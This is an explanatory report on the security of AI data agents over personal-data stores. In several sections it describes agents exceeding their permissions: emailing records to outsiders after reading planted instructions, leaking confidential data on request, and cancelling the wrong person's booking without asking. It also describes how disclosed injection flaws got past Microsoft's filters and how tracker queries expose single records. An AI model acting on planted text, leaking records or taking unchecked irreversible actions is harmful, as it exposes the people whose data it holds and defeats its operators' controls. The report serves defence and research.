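A data agent reads text written by outsiders, and its language model can't reliably tell that text from its instructions. An outsider can therefore sometimes get the agent to collect records and send them out by writing instructions in a web form. This is a confused-deputy attack, in which the agent uses its own permissions to act for someone who never logs in. Researchers have made it work on products from Microsoft and Salesforce. Criminals have also started planting text for agents, mostly on web pages, but as of July 2026 no theft from a decision-support data store by this method seems to have been publicly confirmed.

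### The missing boundary between data and instructions

Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. The hypothetical benefits office might have a website where claimants type a reference number to check on a claim. A careless programmer might have the website paste that input directly into a SQL query. Someone could then type a number followed by a fragment of SQL, and the database would run the fragment, because it receives a single string of text with no sign of which part the programmer wrote.

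Programmers solved this with the parameterised query. The website sends the database a query with a blank in it, and what the query will do is fixed before the claimant's entry fills the blank. The database can only compare the entry with reference numbers, so an entry made of SQL matches no claim. This works for any entry, so the programmer does not have to guess what an attacker might type.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, explains that a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. When a caseworker asks the benefits agent to summarise a letter, the model receives the office's standing instructions, the caseworker's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. Developers can put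 markers around the letter and train the model to give the office's instructions priority. Both make the model less likely to follow instructions in the letter. But the markers are also tokens, and the model may not apply the priority it has learned to a letter unlike those in its training.

Parameterised queries don't protect a data agent from instructions planted in a form, ticket or document. The planted text can ask for records in ordinary English, without any SQL. The agent then writes a correct query and runs it under a valid login, so the query passes every check the database makes.

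David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could have added the missing check to its compiler, but nobody knows how to add an equivalent check to a model. David C therefore advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed and to limit what the agent can then do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that a company can't solve this problem once and move on. Gavish works on security at Google, which sells such agents and would benefit if it could claim to have solved it.

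The argument applies only to current models, and someone may yet design a model that keeps instructions apart from data. It also applies only to the model itself, and ordinary software around the model can still stop records from leaving.

An attacker can keep trying, so even a defence that usually works may eventually fail. If each planted letter had an independent 1% chance of fooling the agent, someone who sent 100 different letters would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

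### Where outsiders can write

Many decision-support stores are meant to take in text written by strangers. The benefits office has to read claimants' letters. A company's customer database collects enquiries from a website form, and its support desk collects tickets and emails.

Researchers have planted text in all of these places. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* describes 2025 demonstrations by the security firm Zenity, which included altered tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work, and documents containing text invisible to human readers. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by the security firm Proofpoint, adds calendar invitations, which can appear in a person's calendar before they accept.

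A comments box can hold a sentence addressed to an agent, but a birth-date field that accepts only dates can't. The letters and medical notes are therefore the most exposed parts of the benefits store. Some data agents also read sample values while planning, so they can encounter such a sentence before they run a query.

Text planted in a form, ticket or document can affect an agent months later. An outsider might fill in a form in March, and nothing would happen until an employee asked the agent about it in May. An agent with memory could also save the text as a note and act on it after someone had deleted the original. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July.

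### Three conditions for a theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: reading private data, reading text that an attacker could have written, and communicating with the outside world.

The benefits agent would meet all three if the office let it answer claimants' letters by email. Someone could write a letter that includes an instruction telling the agent to put other people's records in its reply. When a caseworker asks the agent to summarise the week's letters and acknowledge each one, the agent might follow that instruction, look up the records and email them to the letter's author. The caseworker would still see a normal summary.

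Removing any one of the agent's three capabilities stops this theft. If the agent can't access records, it has none to send, and if it can't read outside letters, the attacker can't reach it. If it can't send anything out, a letter might still make it write a strange summary, but the records would stay in the office.

The third capability is the easiest to overlook, because email is only one way to send data out. An agent that can open web pages also passes information to the owner of each site it visits, since the site receives the agent's request. An office that turns off email could therefore wrongly believe that data can no longer leave.

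Delegated access limits the first capability but does not remove it. The letter in the example could then expose only the records of the caseworker's own clients instead of the whole store, but the agent would still give those clients' medical notes to a stranger.

Willison's three conditions concern theft, so an office could pass his test and still have its records altered or make wrong decisions. An agent needs only outside text and permission to change records to do harm. A planted sentence could get it to replace the bank account on somebody's claim without any data leaving the office. An agent that can only advise is exposed too. David C describes a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening software to approve the candidate. A claimant could try the same on the benefits office's fraud scoring program if it used a language model to read letters.

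### What researchers have disclosed

Four disclosures from 2025 and 2026 concern agents that companies were already using on their own email, files and customer records.

| Flaw | Where the planted text went | Reported | Fixed | Severity (out of 10) | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 | None |
| ForcedLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | A website's enquiry form | July 2025 | By September 2025 | 9.4 | None reported |
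| ShareLeak, in Microsoft Copilot Studio | A form's comments field | November 2025 | January 2026 | 7.5 | None |
| PipeLeak, in Salesforce Agentforce | A website's enquiry form | By April 2026 | By April 2026 | None published | None reported |

**EchoLeak.** Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by looking up their emails and files. The research team Aim Labs found that one email from an outsider could make it send out any of the data it had gathered for an answer, without the recipient clicking on anything, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, that the email got past both a Microsoft filter designed to catch such attacks and a feature that removes links from Copilot's answers.

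Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* includes Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached sensitive user data. Microsoft runs the service, so it is better placed than its customers to know, but it also has an interest in reporting no harm. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked on a live product.

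**ForcedLeak.** Agentforce lets companies build agents that work on the customer records they keep with Salesforce. Noma Security, which found the flaw, planted text in Web-to-Lead, a website form that collects enquiries from possible customers. The text went into the database with the rest of the enquiry, and an agent later read it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with the form switched on.

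Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce fixed the flaw by letting its agents send output only to web addresses on a trusted list, and by taking back control of an expired web domain that attackers could have exploited. An agent might still follow planted text, but it could no longer send the result to an arbitrary website. The list is sturdier than trying to recognise malicious text because it does not depend on how the attacker words the request, but it does not cover other ways data could leave.

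Findings from April 2026 showed that data could also leave by email. Capsule Security planted text in the same kind of enquiry form, and when an employee later asked an Agentforce agent to review the enquiry, the agent fetched customer records and emailed them out. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that one form entry could extract many records at once. Capsule called this flaw PipeLeak.

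Salesforce acknowledged the prompt injection but said the leak depended on how a customer had configured the agent, since customers could require a person to approve its actions. Capsule replied that constant approvals defeat the purpose of an autonomous agent. Salesforce then said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and made human confirmation the default for emails, according to Claw Times. By changing the default, Salesforce largely conceded that its standard settings had left companies exposed, and few customers would have known to change them.

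Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, concerned Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The researchers typed instructions into the comments field of a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists. The software added the comment to the agent's standing instructions, and the agent treated the comment as an order. It could then collect names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and email them out. CSO Online reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious, but the agent still sent the data.

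Microsoft patched ShareLeak 52 days after Capsule reported it, according to Claw Times's dates. A week later it published a brief official notice, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and Capsule's explanation followed in April. The delay gave Microsoft time to protect customers before anyone else learned how the attack worked, but customers could not know during those weeks that their forms were a risk.

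An earlier case in Copilot Studio suggests why such findings recur. In 2025 Zenity built a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had made with the tool, and showed that an email could make it reply with customer data. The demonstration did not touch McKinsey's live system, but in *AgentFlayer* Zenity Labs faulted McKinsey for letting any incoming email trigger its agent. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. In an account that Cloud Security Alliance published, the researchers said the fix seemed to be mainly a filter that recognised their particular text. David C warns against relying on such filters, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. Less than a year after Zenity's disclosure, Capsule found another way into agents built with Copilot Studio.

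All of these researchers work for firms that may benefit from alarm about security. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, which are often overhyped, but still calls Zenity's "sobering reading". Microsoft and Salesforce changed their products in response to the research, which is better evidence that the flaws were real.

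The severity scores come from CVSS, a standard scale that rates how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much harm it could do. They don't reflect how many records a customer's store holds. According to STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), the ShareLeak attacker needed no login and no action by a user, and could read data but not alter it. The flaw scored 7.5, which counts as high, while Microsoft separately labelled it "Critical". A benefits office should care more about what its own agent can reach than about the difference between 7.5 and 9.4.

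Disclosures continued through the summer of 2026. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined prompt injection with two long-known kinds of web bug. One click on a link let an attacker steal emails, files and the one-time codes used as a second proof of identity. Those codes expire quickly, but an attacker who already had the password could use them to pass the second identity check, which Snowflake's customers lacked. Varonis found another Copilot flaw that worked through a link, and Microsoft patched it in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* showed Atlassian's agent leaking tickets and internal documents even though the customer's organisation had restricted its web searches.

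### Have criminals used planted text?

Some attackers have planted instructions in text that agents read, but the known cases are mostly crude and aim at things other than stores of records. Lists of incidents can overstate how often criminals succeed, because they may count researchers' tests as attacks. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes Capsule's findings as flaws that someone exploited "in practice". CSO Online describes only researchers' tests, and Microsoft's status for ShareLeak was "Not Exploited".

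In April 2026, Google reported the broadest search for real cases, which looked for planted text across the public web. Its researchers searched for common phrases in an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month, had a model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. Most of the early matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the rest were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or requests that agents leave the site alone. A small number were simple attempts to steal data. Google found little sign that attackers had adopted the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025, but malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

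This is useful evidence about web pages but weak evidence about stores of personal data, because Google's archive contains no emails, support tickets or claim forms. The researchers' search would miss a criminal who planted text in a benefits application, or one who avoided the phrases they searched for.

Other reports do describe criminals planting text for agents to read. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* documents cases on the web, including one, described by Proofpoint, in which a scam page hid text meant to make an AI reviewer approve its advertising. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In both cases the criminals wanted approval or payment from the agent, not records.

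Criminals may be getting closer to using planted text against stores of records. Proofpoint found tools on underground forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing such text. One sample looked like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contained instructions for any agent reading it to send out the company's spreadsheets. Many antivirus programs scanned the file and found nothing wrong. Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the sample as its maker hoped, and described the tools as experimental.

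Proofpoint also noted in July that most reporting on the subject still came from research. It suggested that criminals have little reason to change methods while tricking people works so well. The Snowflake thefts, which needed only stolen passwords, support this. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) put the number of confirmed victims of prompt injection at a handful. Darktrace sells email security, so it would have little reason to understate the number.

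The absence of known thefts is only partly reassuring, because victims could not easily recognise one. A redirected agent's queries can look legitimate in the logs, so an organisation would need a record of what the agent had read to discover the cause. Many probably record only what it did. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output along with every use of a tool, though for a benefits agent that log would be a second store of medical notes.

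Even so, such thefts are probably still rare. Security firms have strong commercial reasons to find and announce the first large one, and intruders who used AI agents in 2026, as in Mexico, didn't need to plant text because they could get in through conventional flaws and weak credentials.

The history of SQL injection suggests that this could change. Researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but by David C's account it peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few of them were protected. Prompt injection got its name in 2022, so a similar delay would put the worst years in the 2030s. One precedent is a poor basis for a date, though, and the wait may be shorter. Companies are connecting agents to their data quickly, and Google points out that more capable agents make better targets, while criminals who use agents themselves can mount attacks more cheaply.

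## Can permitted queries add up to a forbidden disclosure?

Two permitted queries can be enough to reveal a record that an organisation would never release individually. This is cumulative disclosure, the release of protected information through several queries that each follow the rules. It can happen without a stolen login or planted text.

Suppose the benefits office limits caseworkers to their own clients' records but lets them ask for totals about anyone, provided that each total covers at least ten households. A caseworker asks the data agent how much the 40 households on one street received in total last month, and the answer is 48,000. The caseworker then asks for the same total without one household, and the answer is 46,500, so that household must have received 1,500. Both queries pass the minimum-size rule because they cover 40 and 39 households.

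### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Computer scientists were working on this problem in the 1970s, as databases began to answer questions on demand. Denning and Schlorer call it the inference problem in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983). Every total contains some information about the records behind it, so someone with enough totals can deduce a single record.

Refusing queries about very large groups as well as very small ones almost never prevents disclosure, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979). The limit on large groups is there because a total for everyone minus a total for everyone except one person exposes that person. Their example is a college database of 12 people that answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10. Dodd is the only female professor of computer science. The database won't give her salary alone, but it will total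 the salaries of all the women ($90,000) and of all the women except female computer science professors ($75,000). The difference is Dodd's salary, $15,000.

A tracker is a group that someone uses to pad out a forbidden question in this way. Some trackers, such as the men in the college example, work against everybody in the database. An attacker adds the salary total for the men plus the target to the total for the women plus the target. This sum counts the target twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the totals for men and for women leaves the target's salary.

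In a store with 2 million records and a minimum group size of ten, any group of 20 to 1,999,980 people could serve as a tracker of this kind. To prevent that, the benefits office would have to refuse every total covering 500,000 people or fewer, so it could no longer get the total for a district of 50,000. Even then, a variant that uses two groups would work until the minimum passed a third of the records. Denning and colleagues concluded that a database can't keep every record secret and also give exact totals for any group a user defines.

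Their evidence is mostly mathematical, and they noted that nobody had definitively studied trackers in real databases. The person asking must also know enough about the target to single out their record. That may not be hard, since Schlorer had found that ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records in a medical database.

The benefits office could publish a fixed set of totals instead of letting users define their own groups. Census agencies do this, after checking that nobody can combine the published figures to work out a withheld one. This approach would suit a table of district totals, but the figures change over time. If one family moves to a street between two weekly tables, the change in the street's total may reveal that family's benefit. Denning and Schlorer thought an organisation could probably ignore such changes if the people asking for statistics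 could not edit the records. Their view is less convincing when an agent can save every week's figures and compare them.

Another option is to record what each person has already learned, which ordinary permissions don't do. *Secure Databases* (1979) observed that access controls did not account for information a database had already given out, and row-level security still checks each query separately. Denning and Schlorer describe an early system, the "audit expert", which recorded every answered query and detected when a new one would expose a single record. Its work for each query grew with the square of the number of records, so a store of 2 million records would need roughly 4 trillion steps per query.

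Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* adds that a refusal can reveal the answer. If the benefits office's system reports "none" for streets where nobody has a certain illness but refuses to answer when there is one case, the refusal reveals that there is a case. Checking each person's query history would also miss two caseworkers who ask one question each and compare the answers.

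### What an agent changes

An agent may do the subtraction as part of ordinary analysis, whereas a person would have to think of it. Suppose a caseworker asks why benefits on a street fell between March and April. The agent splits the total by type of benefit, then by household size, and compares the months until it finds the source of the fall. It reports that a household of five lost its disability benefit. A caseworker who knows the street can probably name the family. Nobody meant to look up that household, and every total the agent requested may have covered more than ten households.

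Agents also make long searches practical. *The Tracker* estimates that someone who knows ten characteristics of a person could find a tracker for them within 1,024 queries. That would be tedious by hand, but it is less than half of the 2,400 queries that the office's agent might run in a day. If all the caseworkers' queries went through a shared service account, the database couldn't keep a separate history for each caseworker.

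Lahjouji and Colaco call cumulative disclosure the outcome most specific to agents and the one that step-by-step controls address least. Researchers have also measured it in tests where several agents pool individually harmless pieces of information. An agent that can search several stores at once has more facts about a person, and so more ways to single them out.

### Differential privacy

The benefits office could also release inexact totals by having the database add a random amount, called noise, to each one. But someone who asks the same question many times can average the answers until the noise cancels out. Dwork explains that storing the first answer and repeating it doesn't solve this, since a user can phrase one question in many ways and no general test can recognise them all as the same. An agent may well phrase the same question differently each time, even if no one intends to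 get round the rule.

Differential privacy sets a limit on how much the noisy answers can reveal about any one person. The definition compares two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains a certain person's record and the other does not. A procedure K for answering questions is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

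Pr[K(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) is in S].

One person's record can make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an answer reveals very little about whether the person is in the database. The limit holds whatever else the reader already knows.

Under the basic composition rule, the parameters of successive queries add up. Fifty queries with a parameter of 0.1 each have a combined parameter of at most 5. The rule covers sequences in which each query depends on earlier answers, as an agent's queries do. The table shows what this could mean to someone who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person is in a database of disability claims.

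| Queries at 0.1 each | Combined parameter, at most | Limit on the shift in odds | The 1% suspicion could rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 times | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 148 times | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 times | 99.6% |

These are worst cases, and most sets of answers would reveal less. Mathematicians have also proved tighter limits for long sequences of queries, though with a small chance that the limit fails. Still, after fifty queries the office could guarantee the claimant very little privacy. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question and mentions typical values between 0.01 and about 1.1, well below 5.

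One person changes a count by at most one, so a count needs little noise. With a privacy parameter of 0.1, the typical error is about 14. If 312 families have waited too long for a housing decision, the agent might tell a caseworker 300 or 325, and either answer would be accurate enough for planning.

Sums of money need much more noise, because the noise has to hide the largest amount any household could receive. If that is 3,000, the typical error at 0.1 is about 42,000, nearly as large as the street's total of 48,000. The same error would hardly matter for a district of 50,000 households with the same average benefit, whose total would be 60 million. NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines on differential privacy in March 2025. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote them, said that small groups tend to stand out more and may need more noise. An office studying a rare illness would therefore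 get its least reliable figures on the people who have it.

More queries make the problem worse. If the benefits office wanted to keep all fifty counts within a combined parameter of 0.1, each query could use only 0.002. The typical error in each count would then be about 700, so an answer of 312 would be meaningless.

Organisations usually set a total "privacy budget". A lecture published by OpenDP, which develops software for differential privacy, describes a system in which each answer uses part of the budget and any query that would exceed what is left is refused. If one in ten of the benefits office's 2,400 daily queries asked for a total, and each answer used 0.1 from a budget of 5, the budget would run out in less than two hours of an eight-hour day. Separate budgets for each caseworker would last longer, but the protection would weaken whenever caseworkers shared their answers or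 the agent saved them in a common memory.

Careful query design can save much of the privacy budget. A single query that counts the claimants in each of the forty districts uses no more of the budget than a count for one district, because each claimant belongs to only one district. Lahjouji and Colaco also describe methods that start with the accuracy a user needs and use as little of the budget as possible to reach it.

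Differential privacy suits totals, but it can't protect a case file that someone needs to read. A caseworker deciding a housing claim needs the family's exact income, while differential privacy is designed to hide what any one record contributes. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, explain that it essentially protects people as if the analysis had not used their information. A housing office can't decide a family's claim without using that family's information. The office would need permissions to control who can read case files, and either differential privacy or a fixed set of tables to protect its totals.

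In one session, an agent might read an exact record, request a noisy total, save a note and send a message. Each step could have its own safeguard, but Lahjouji and Colaco find no way yet to combine those safeguards into a guarantee for the whole sequence.

### Tracing data through an agent's memory

Lahjouji and Colaco compared nine kinds of safeguard and found that only information-flow control covers both cumulative disclosure and inference across sessions, the two risks with the least protection. Information-flow control labels data by sensitivity or origin and enforces limits on where the data may go. If the benefits agent used medical notes to compile a list of households for early review, the list would keep the medical label when the agent saved it or passed it to another agent.

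The comparison is the survey's interpretation of the research, not a test of working systems, and it rates information-flow control as "emerging" rather than mature. The finding also needs qualifying for the street example, where both totals would carry a label for benefit amounts. The office would have to either let caseworkers see totals with that label, which would allow the subtraction, or withhold both totals. Labels are better at controlling who receives data than at limiting what someone can calculate from it.

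Labels would help most with an agent's memory. Suppose a disability specialist asks the agent which households need early review, and the agent saves its answer. Later, a housing caseworker with no access to medical notes asks a similar question, and the agent gives them the saved list. The list contains no medical information, but being on it suggests that someone in the household is ill. The database can't block this disclosure because the agent answers from memory without querying it.

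In *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance*, Sangaraju and Vissa (2026) propose a check for this case. In their example, a finance department's agent uses customers' incomes to pick out 12,400 high-value customers and saves the list. A marketing agent then asks for high-value customers. Marketing is not allowed to see incomes, but most shared memory would release the list because it contains no incomes.

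Their system records each result's lineage, meaning the tables, columns and filters that produced it. When someone asks for a saved result, the system compares the sensitive columns in the lineage with that person's permissions. If the result drew on a forbidden column, the system looks for an older result that didn't. If it finds none, the agent computes a new answer from data the person may use.

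Sangaraju and Vissa tested the idea in a simulation with three departments. Without the check, shared memory had a leak rate of 18.8% on a small invented database and 25.5% on one based on TPC-H, a standard benchmark that imitates business data. With the check, the rate was zero. They note that the zero follows from a mathematical proof and is not an experimental finding. The other two rates depend on the mix of requests the researchers chose, so they do not indicate how often companies' agents leak.

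The check reduced the share of requests for which agents could reuse a saved result from about 96% to about 82%, so they had to run roughly 14 more queries for every 100 requests. The check itself took at most 14 microseconds.

The proof assumes that the lineage is complete. When the lineage included only half of the columns used, the leak rate was 16.3% on the small database, nearly as high as with no check, and 10.3% on the larger one. The simulation showed no leaks once the lineage was 75% complete on the small database and 90% complete on the larger one. Sangaraju and Vissa recommend at least 90%, but a lineage that is 90% complete might still omit the one column needed to detect a leak.

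A further trial of the system used a real language model to write the queries and a program to extract each query's lineage automatically. There were no leaks, but the trial had only nine requests. Four used saved results and five needed new queries. Two of the nine triggered the check.

The extraction program has a known gap in how it handles views, which are stored queries that look like tables and are common in databases. It may record a view's name without the columns behind it, so a view called "customer summary" could hide the use of incomes. Sangaraju and Vissa argue that such gaps would only make the system block too much, because it treats a result as fully sensitive when extraction fails. That seems too optimistic, because if the program reads the view's name and reports no error, the lineage looks complete and the system could release the result.

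The check also blocks some harmless results. For example, a housing caseworker could not retrieve a national count of disability claimants if the agent had used medical notes to compute it. The office could exempt totals it considers safe, but deciding which totals are safe raises the inference problem again.

Sangaraju and Vissa acknowledge that their system judges one retrieval at a time and can't prevent someone from combining several permitted results. They suggest pairing it with differential privacy and monitoring of how people use the results. If a caseworker is allowed to see benefit totals, the agent could supply both 48,000 and 46,500 from memory, because each would pass the check.

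## How often do agents leak data or follow planted instructions in tests?

The rates range from almost zero to more than 90%, depending on the agent, the attack and what the testers count as a failure. In a test of six data agents, one commercial agent resisted all but one of 150 attempts to hijack it but gave the attacker's false figure in more than half of the tests designed to mislead it. Agents also leak data when nobody attacks them. In another study, agents looked up customers by name and zip code. When the lookup returned a different customer with the same name, the agents revealed that person's data in more than 90% of conversations.

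### Attacks on six data agents

Wang and colleagues used a language model to help generate 350 test attacks and ran them on six systems. Four are open-source programs (DataInterpreter, DB-GPT, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA), and two are commercial services tested in May 2026 (Databricks' Genie and the agent in Google's BigQuery). BigQuery's agent can only write SQL, so they ran only 275 of the attacks on it. They also repeated all 350 on DB-GPT with three other language models, for a total of 3,075 runs. The databases came from a public benchmark of business data, not from any company's live records.

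Each attack had one of three goals. Hijacking means getting the agent to do something its rules forbid, such as disclosing protected records. Misleading means getting it to report a false result that the attacker chose. Draining means making it waste time and computing power. The attacker was either an outsider who had planted material in the data or a dishonest employee who asked the agent questions.

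The table shows the average attack success rate for each goal, meaning the share of attempts that achieved it. A hijack counted as successful if it had any unauthorised effect, even one confined to a single reply. An attempt to mislead succeeded if the agent's figure was within 10% of the attacker's. An attempt to drain succeeded if the agent used more than five times the tokens or time of a normal request.

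| System | Hijack | Mislead | Drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInterpreter | 24% | 4% | 5% |
| DB-GPT | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| DeepAnalyze | 23% | 71% | 41% |
| LAMBDA | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| Databricks | 1% | 57% | 55% |
| BigQuery | 14% | 60% | 9% |

The four open-source systems fully blocked between 59% and 77% of the hijacks, but these rates are a poor guide to how much harm the remaining hijacks did. Hijacks succeeded most often against DB-GPT, but it runs its code in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, and none of them got out. Fewer succeeded against DataInterpreter, but 9% of all attempts on it reached the host computer, the network or files outside its workspace, the largest share for any of the four.

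DataInterpreter's attack success rates were low because it often malfunctioned, not because it had good defences. It often failed to connect to the database, so the attacks could not work. In the tests that tried to mislead it, it often reported zero, which counted as resistance because zero was far from the attacker's figure. Such an agent would be useless to a caseworker, so a low attack success rate means little unless the agent can also do its ordinary work.

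Databricks' agent blocked 149 of 150 hijacking attempts, in many cases citing the policy it had to follow. The one that succeeded was a cumulative disclosure attack, and 6 of 50 such attacks succeeded against BigQuery's agent. Wang and colleagues conclude that strong instructions, kept in view throughout a session, can substantially reduce hijacking. However, Databricks' database permissions were also in force, and the test does not separate their effect from that of the instructions.

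Both commercial agents did much worse when an attacker gave them false information. In two of the four kinds of misleading attack, they accepted the attacker's version in 80% to 88% of cases. In these tests, the agent found two conflicting sources, one of them planted, and had no rule about which to trust. Agents tended to believe a document over the database, and a document that looked newer or more detailed over an older one.

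Suppose the benefits office keeps its income limits in the database, and someone gets a document with a false limit into the agent's files. The agent might then tell caseworkers that ineligible families qualify. A filter that looks for leaked data would not detect this, because no record would leave the office. The attacker would still need a way to get the document in. The attack might also be less reliable in ordinary use, because the researchers gave BigQuery the planted documents as plain text and skipped its usual step of extracting text from files.

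**Wasted resources.** The draining attacks could matter to an office where 800 caseworkers share one agent. Successful attacks of one kind made LAMBDA take 46 times as long as normal on average, and eight runs passed the 30-minute limit. The success rate for draining depends heavily on the threshold the researchers chose. If they had required ten times the normal resource use instead of five, DB-GPT's rate would have fallen from 34% to 13%. The rates for misleading attacks are less sensitive to the threshold. DeepAnalyze's would have fallen only from 71% to 68% if an attack counted as successful only when the agent's figure came within 1% of the attacker's.

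Wang and colleagues set all their attacks before testing began and did not adapt them to each system. A determined attacker would adapt them and might succeed more often. The averages also depend on which kinds of attack the researchers included, and with only 25 cases of each kind, a single case moves the rate for that kind by four percentage points. The researchers also could not see the commercial agents' internal steps, so a hijack of Databricks that left no visible sign could have gone uncounted.

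### Changing the model

When DB-GPT used its original language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, 126 of the 350 attacks (36%) succeeded. The number dropped to 64 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 with GPT-5.2 and 58 with Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model redistributes the risk without removing it. One kind of hijack succeeded about twice as often with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 as with DeepSeek, and conflicting policy documents also misled Sonnet more easily.

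That conclusion understates the gain, because all three replacements cut the number of successful attacks by about half, though about one attack in six still succeeded with each. The program around the model also matters. LAMBDA and DB-GPT both ran DeepSeek-V3.2, but attackers misled LAMBDA in 23% of attempts and DB-GPT in 31%.

All four models were out of date by late 2026. Newer ones are probably harder to hijack, because developers train models to resist planted instructions. They may not be harder to mislead, since a false income limit contains no instruction to resist. The agent has to notice that the document stating the limit has no authority, and even a more capable model can't do that if nothing in the files shows who wrote it.

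### Requests that an agent should refuse

An agent can also leak data simply because somebody asks for it. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce's research group, tested this in two Salesforce systems filled with more than 83,000 invented business records. The researchers gave agents ordinary sales and service tasks, but also asked for information the agents should have refused to give, such as other customers' phone numbers or orders, internal figures, and confidential company rules such as unpublished prices.

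With standard instructions, most of the nine models declined none or one of 240 confidential requests, and the best declined seven. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to turn down requests for sensitive information, refusals of single-question requests rose to 63% for GPT-4o mini and 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only to 2% for Llama 4 Maverick. The instruction usually worked less well in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell to 48%. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook such rules as they focus on the conversation and the task.

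The researchers also report that the added instruction made agents worse at their work, but their figures only partly support this. On single questions, only two of the nine models lost more than one percentage point on the tasks compared. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost the most, falling from 39% to 33%. In longer conversations, six of the nine lost more than a point, while Llama 4 Maverick gained six points.

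An agent that fails to refuse also does not always leak data. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each agent had refused or had recognised that the information was confidential, but not whether the reply contained anything secret. These agents often failed at ordinary lookups, so many of them may have looked for the confidential data and found nothing. The benefits office would still be at risk, because a more capable agent with the same willingness would find the data.

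The models in *CRMArena-Pro* date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with current ones. The 2026 journal version by Huang et al. repeats the finding of near-zero awareness. Newer models may do better, since those that Siu and colleagues tested refused most unauthorised requests when given a list of the user's permissions. But that test used different requests, so comparing the two doesn't show whether models have improved.

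*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests published in September, comes closer to measuring leaks directly. In four of its 35 tasks, an agent holds customer records that mix shareable and protected fields, and the scoring checks whether protected fields reached the other party. In one of these tasks, a request for the whole file appears to come from a regulator. Four tasks can show that a particular agent fails, but they are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

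### Two customers with the same name

Agents can expose or damage someone's records by mistaking one person for another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, studied how much this depends on the agent's search tool. They asked 36 agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named passenger's flight reservation, when two records matched the name. The search tool either listed both records, showed one and gave the total as two, or showed one with no sign of the other.

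When the tool listed both records, the agents went ahead without asking in 20% of runs. They did so in 54% of runs when it showed one record and a total of two, and in 79% when it gave no hint of the second, almost the same as the 80% when only one record existed. Many agents that ignored the total mentioned it in their reasoning.

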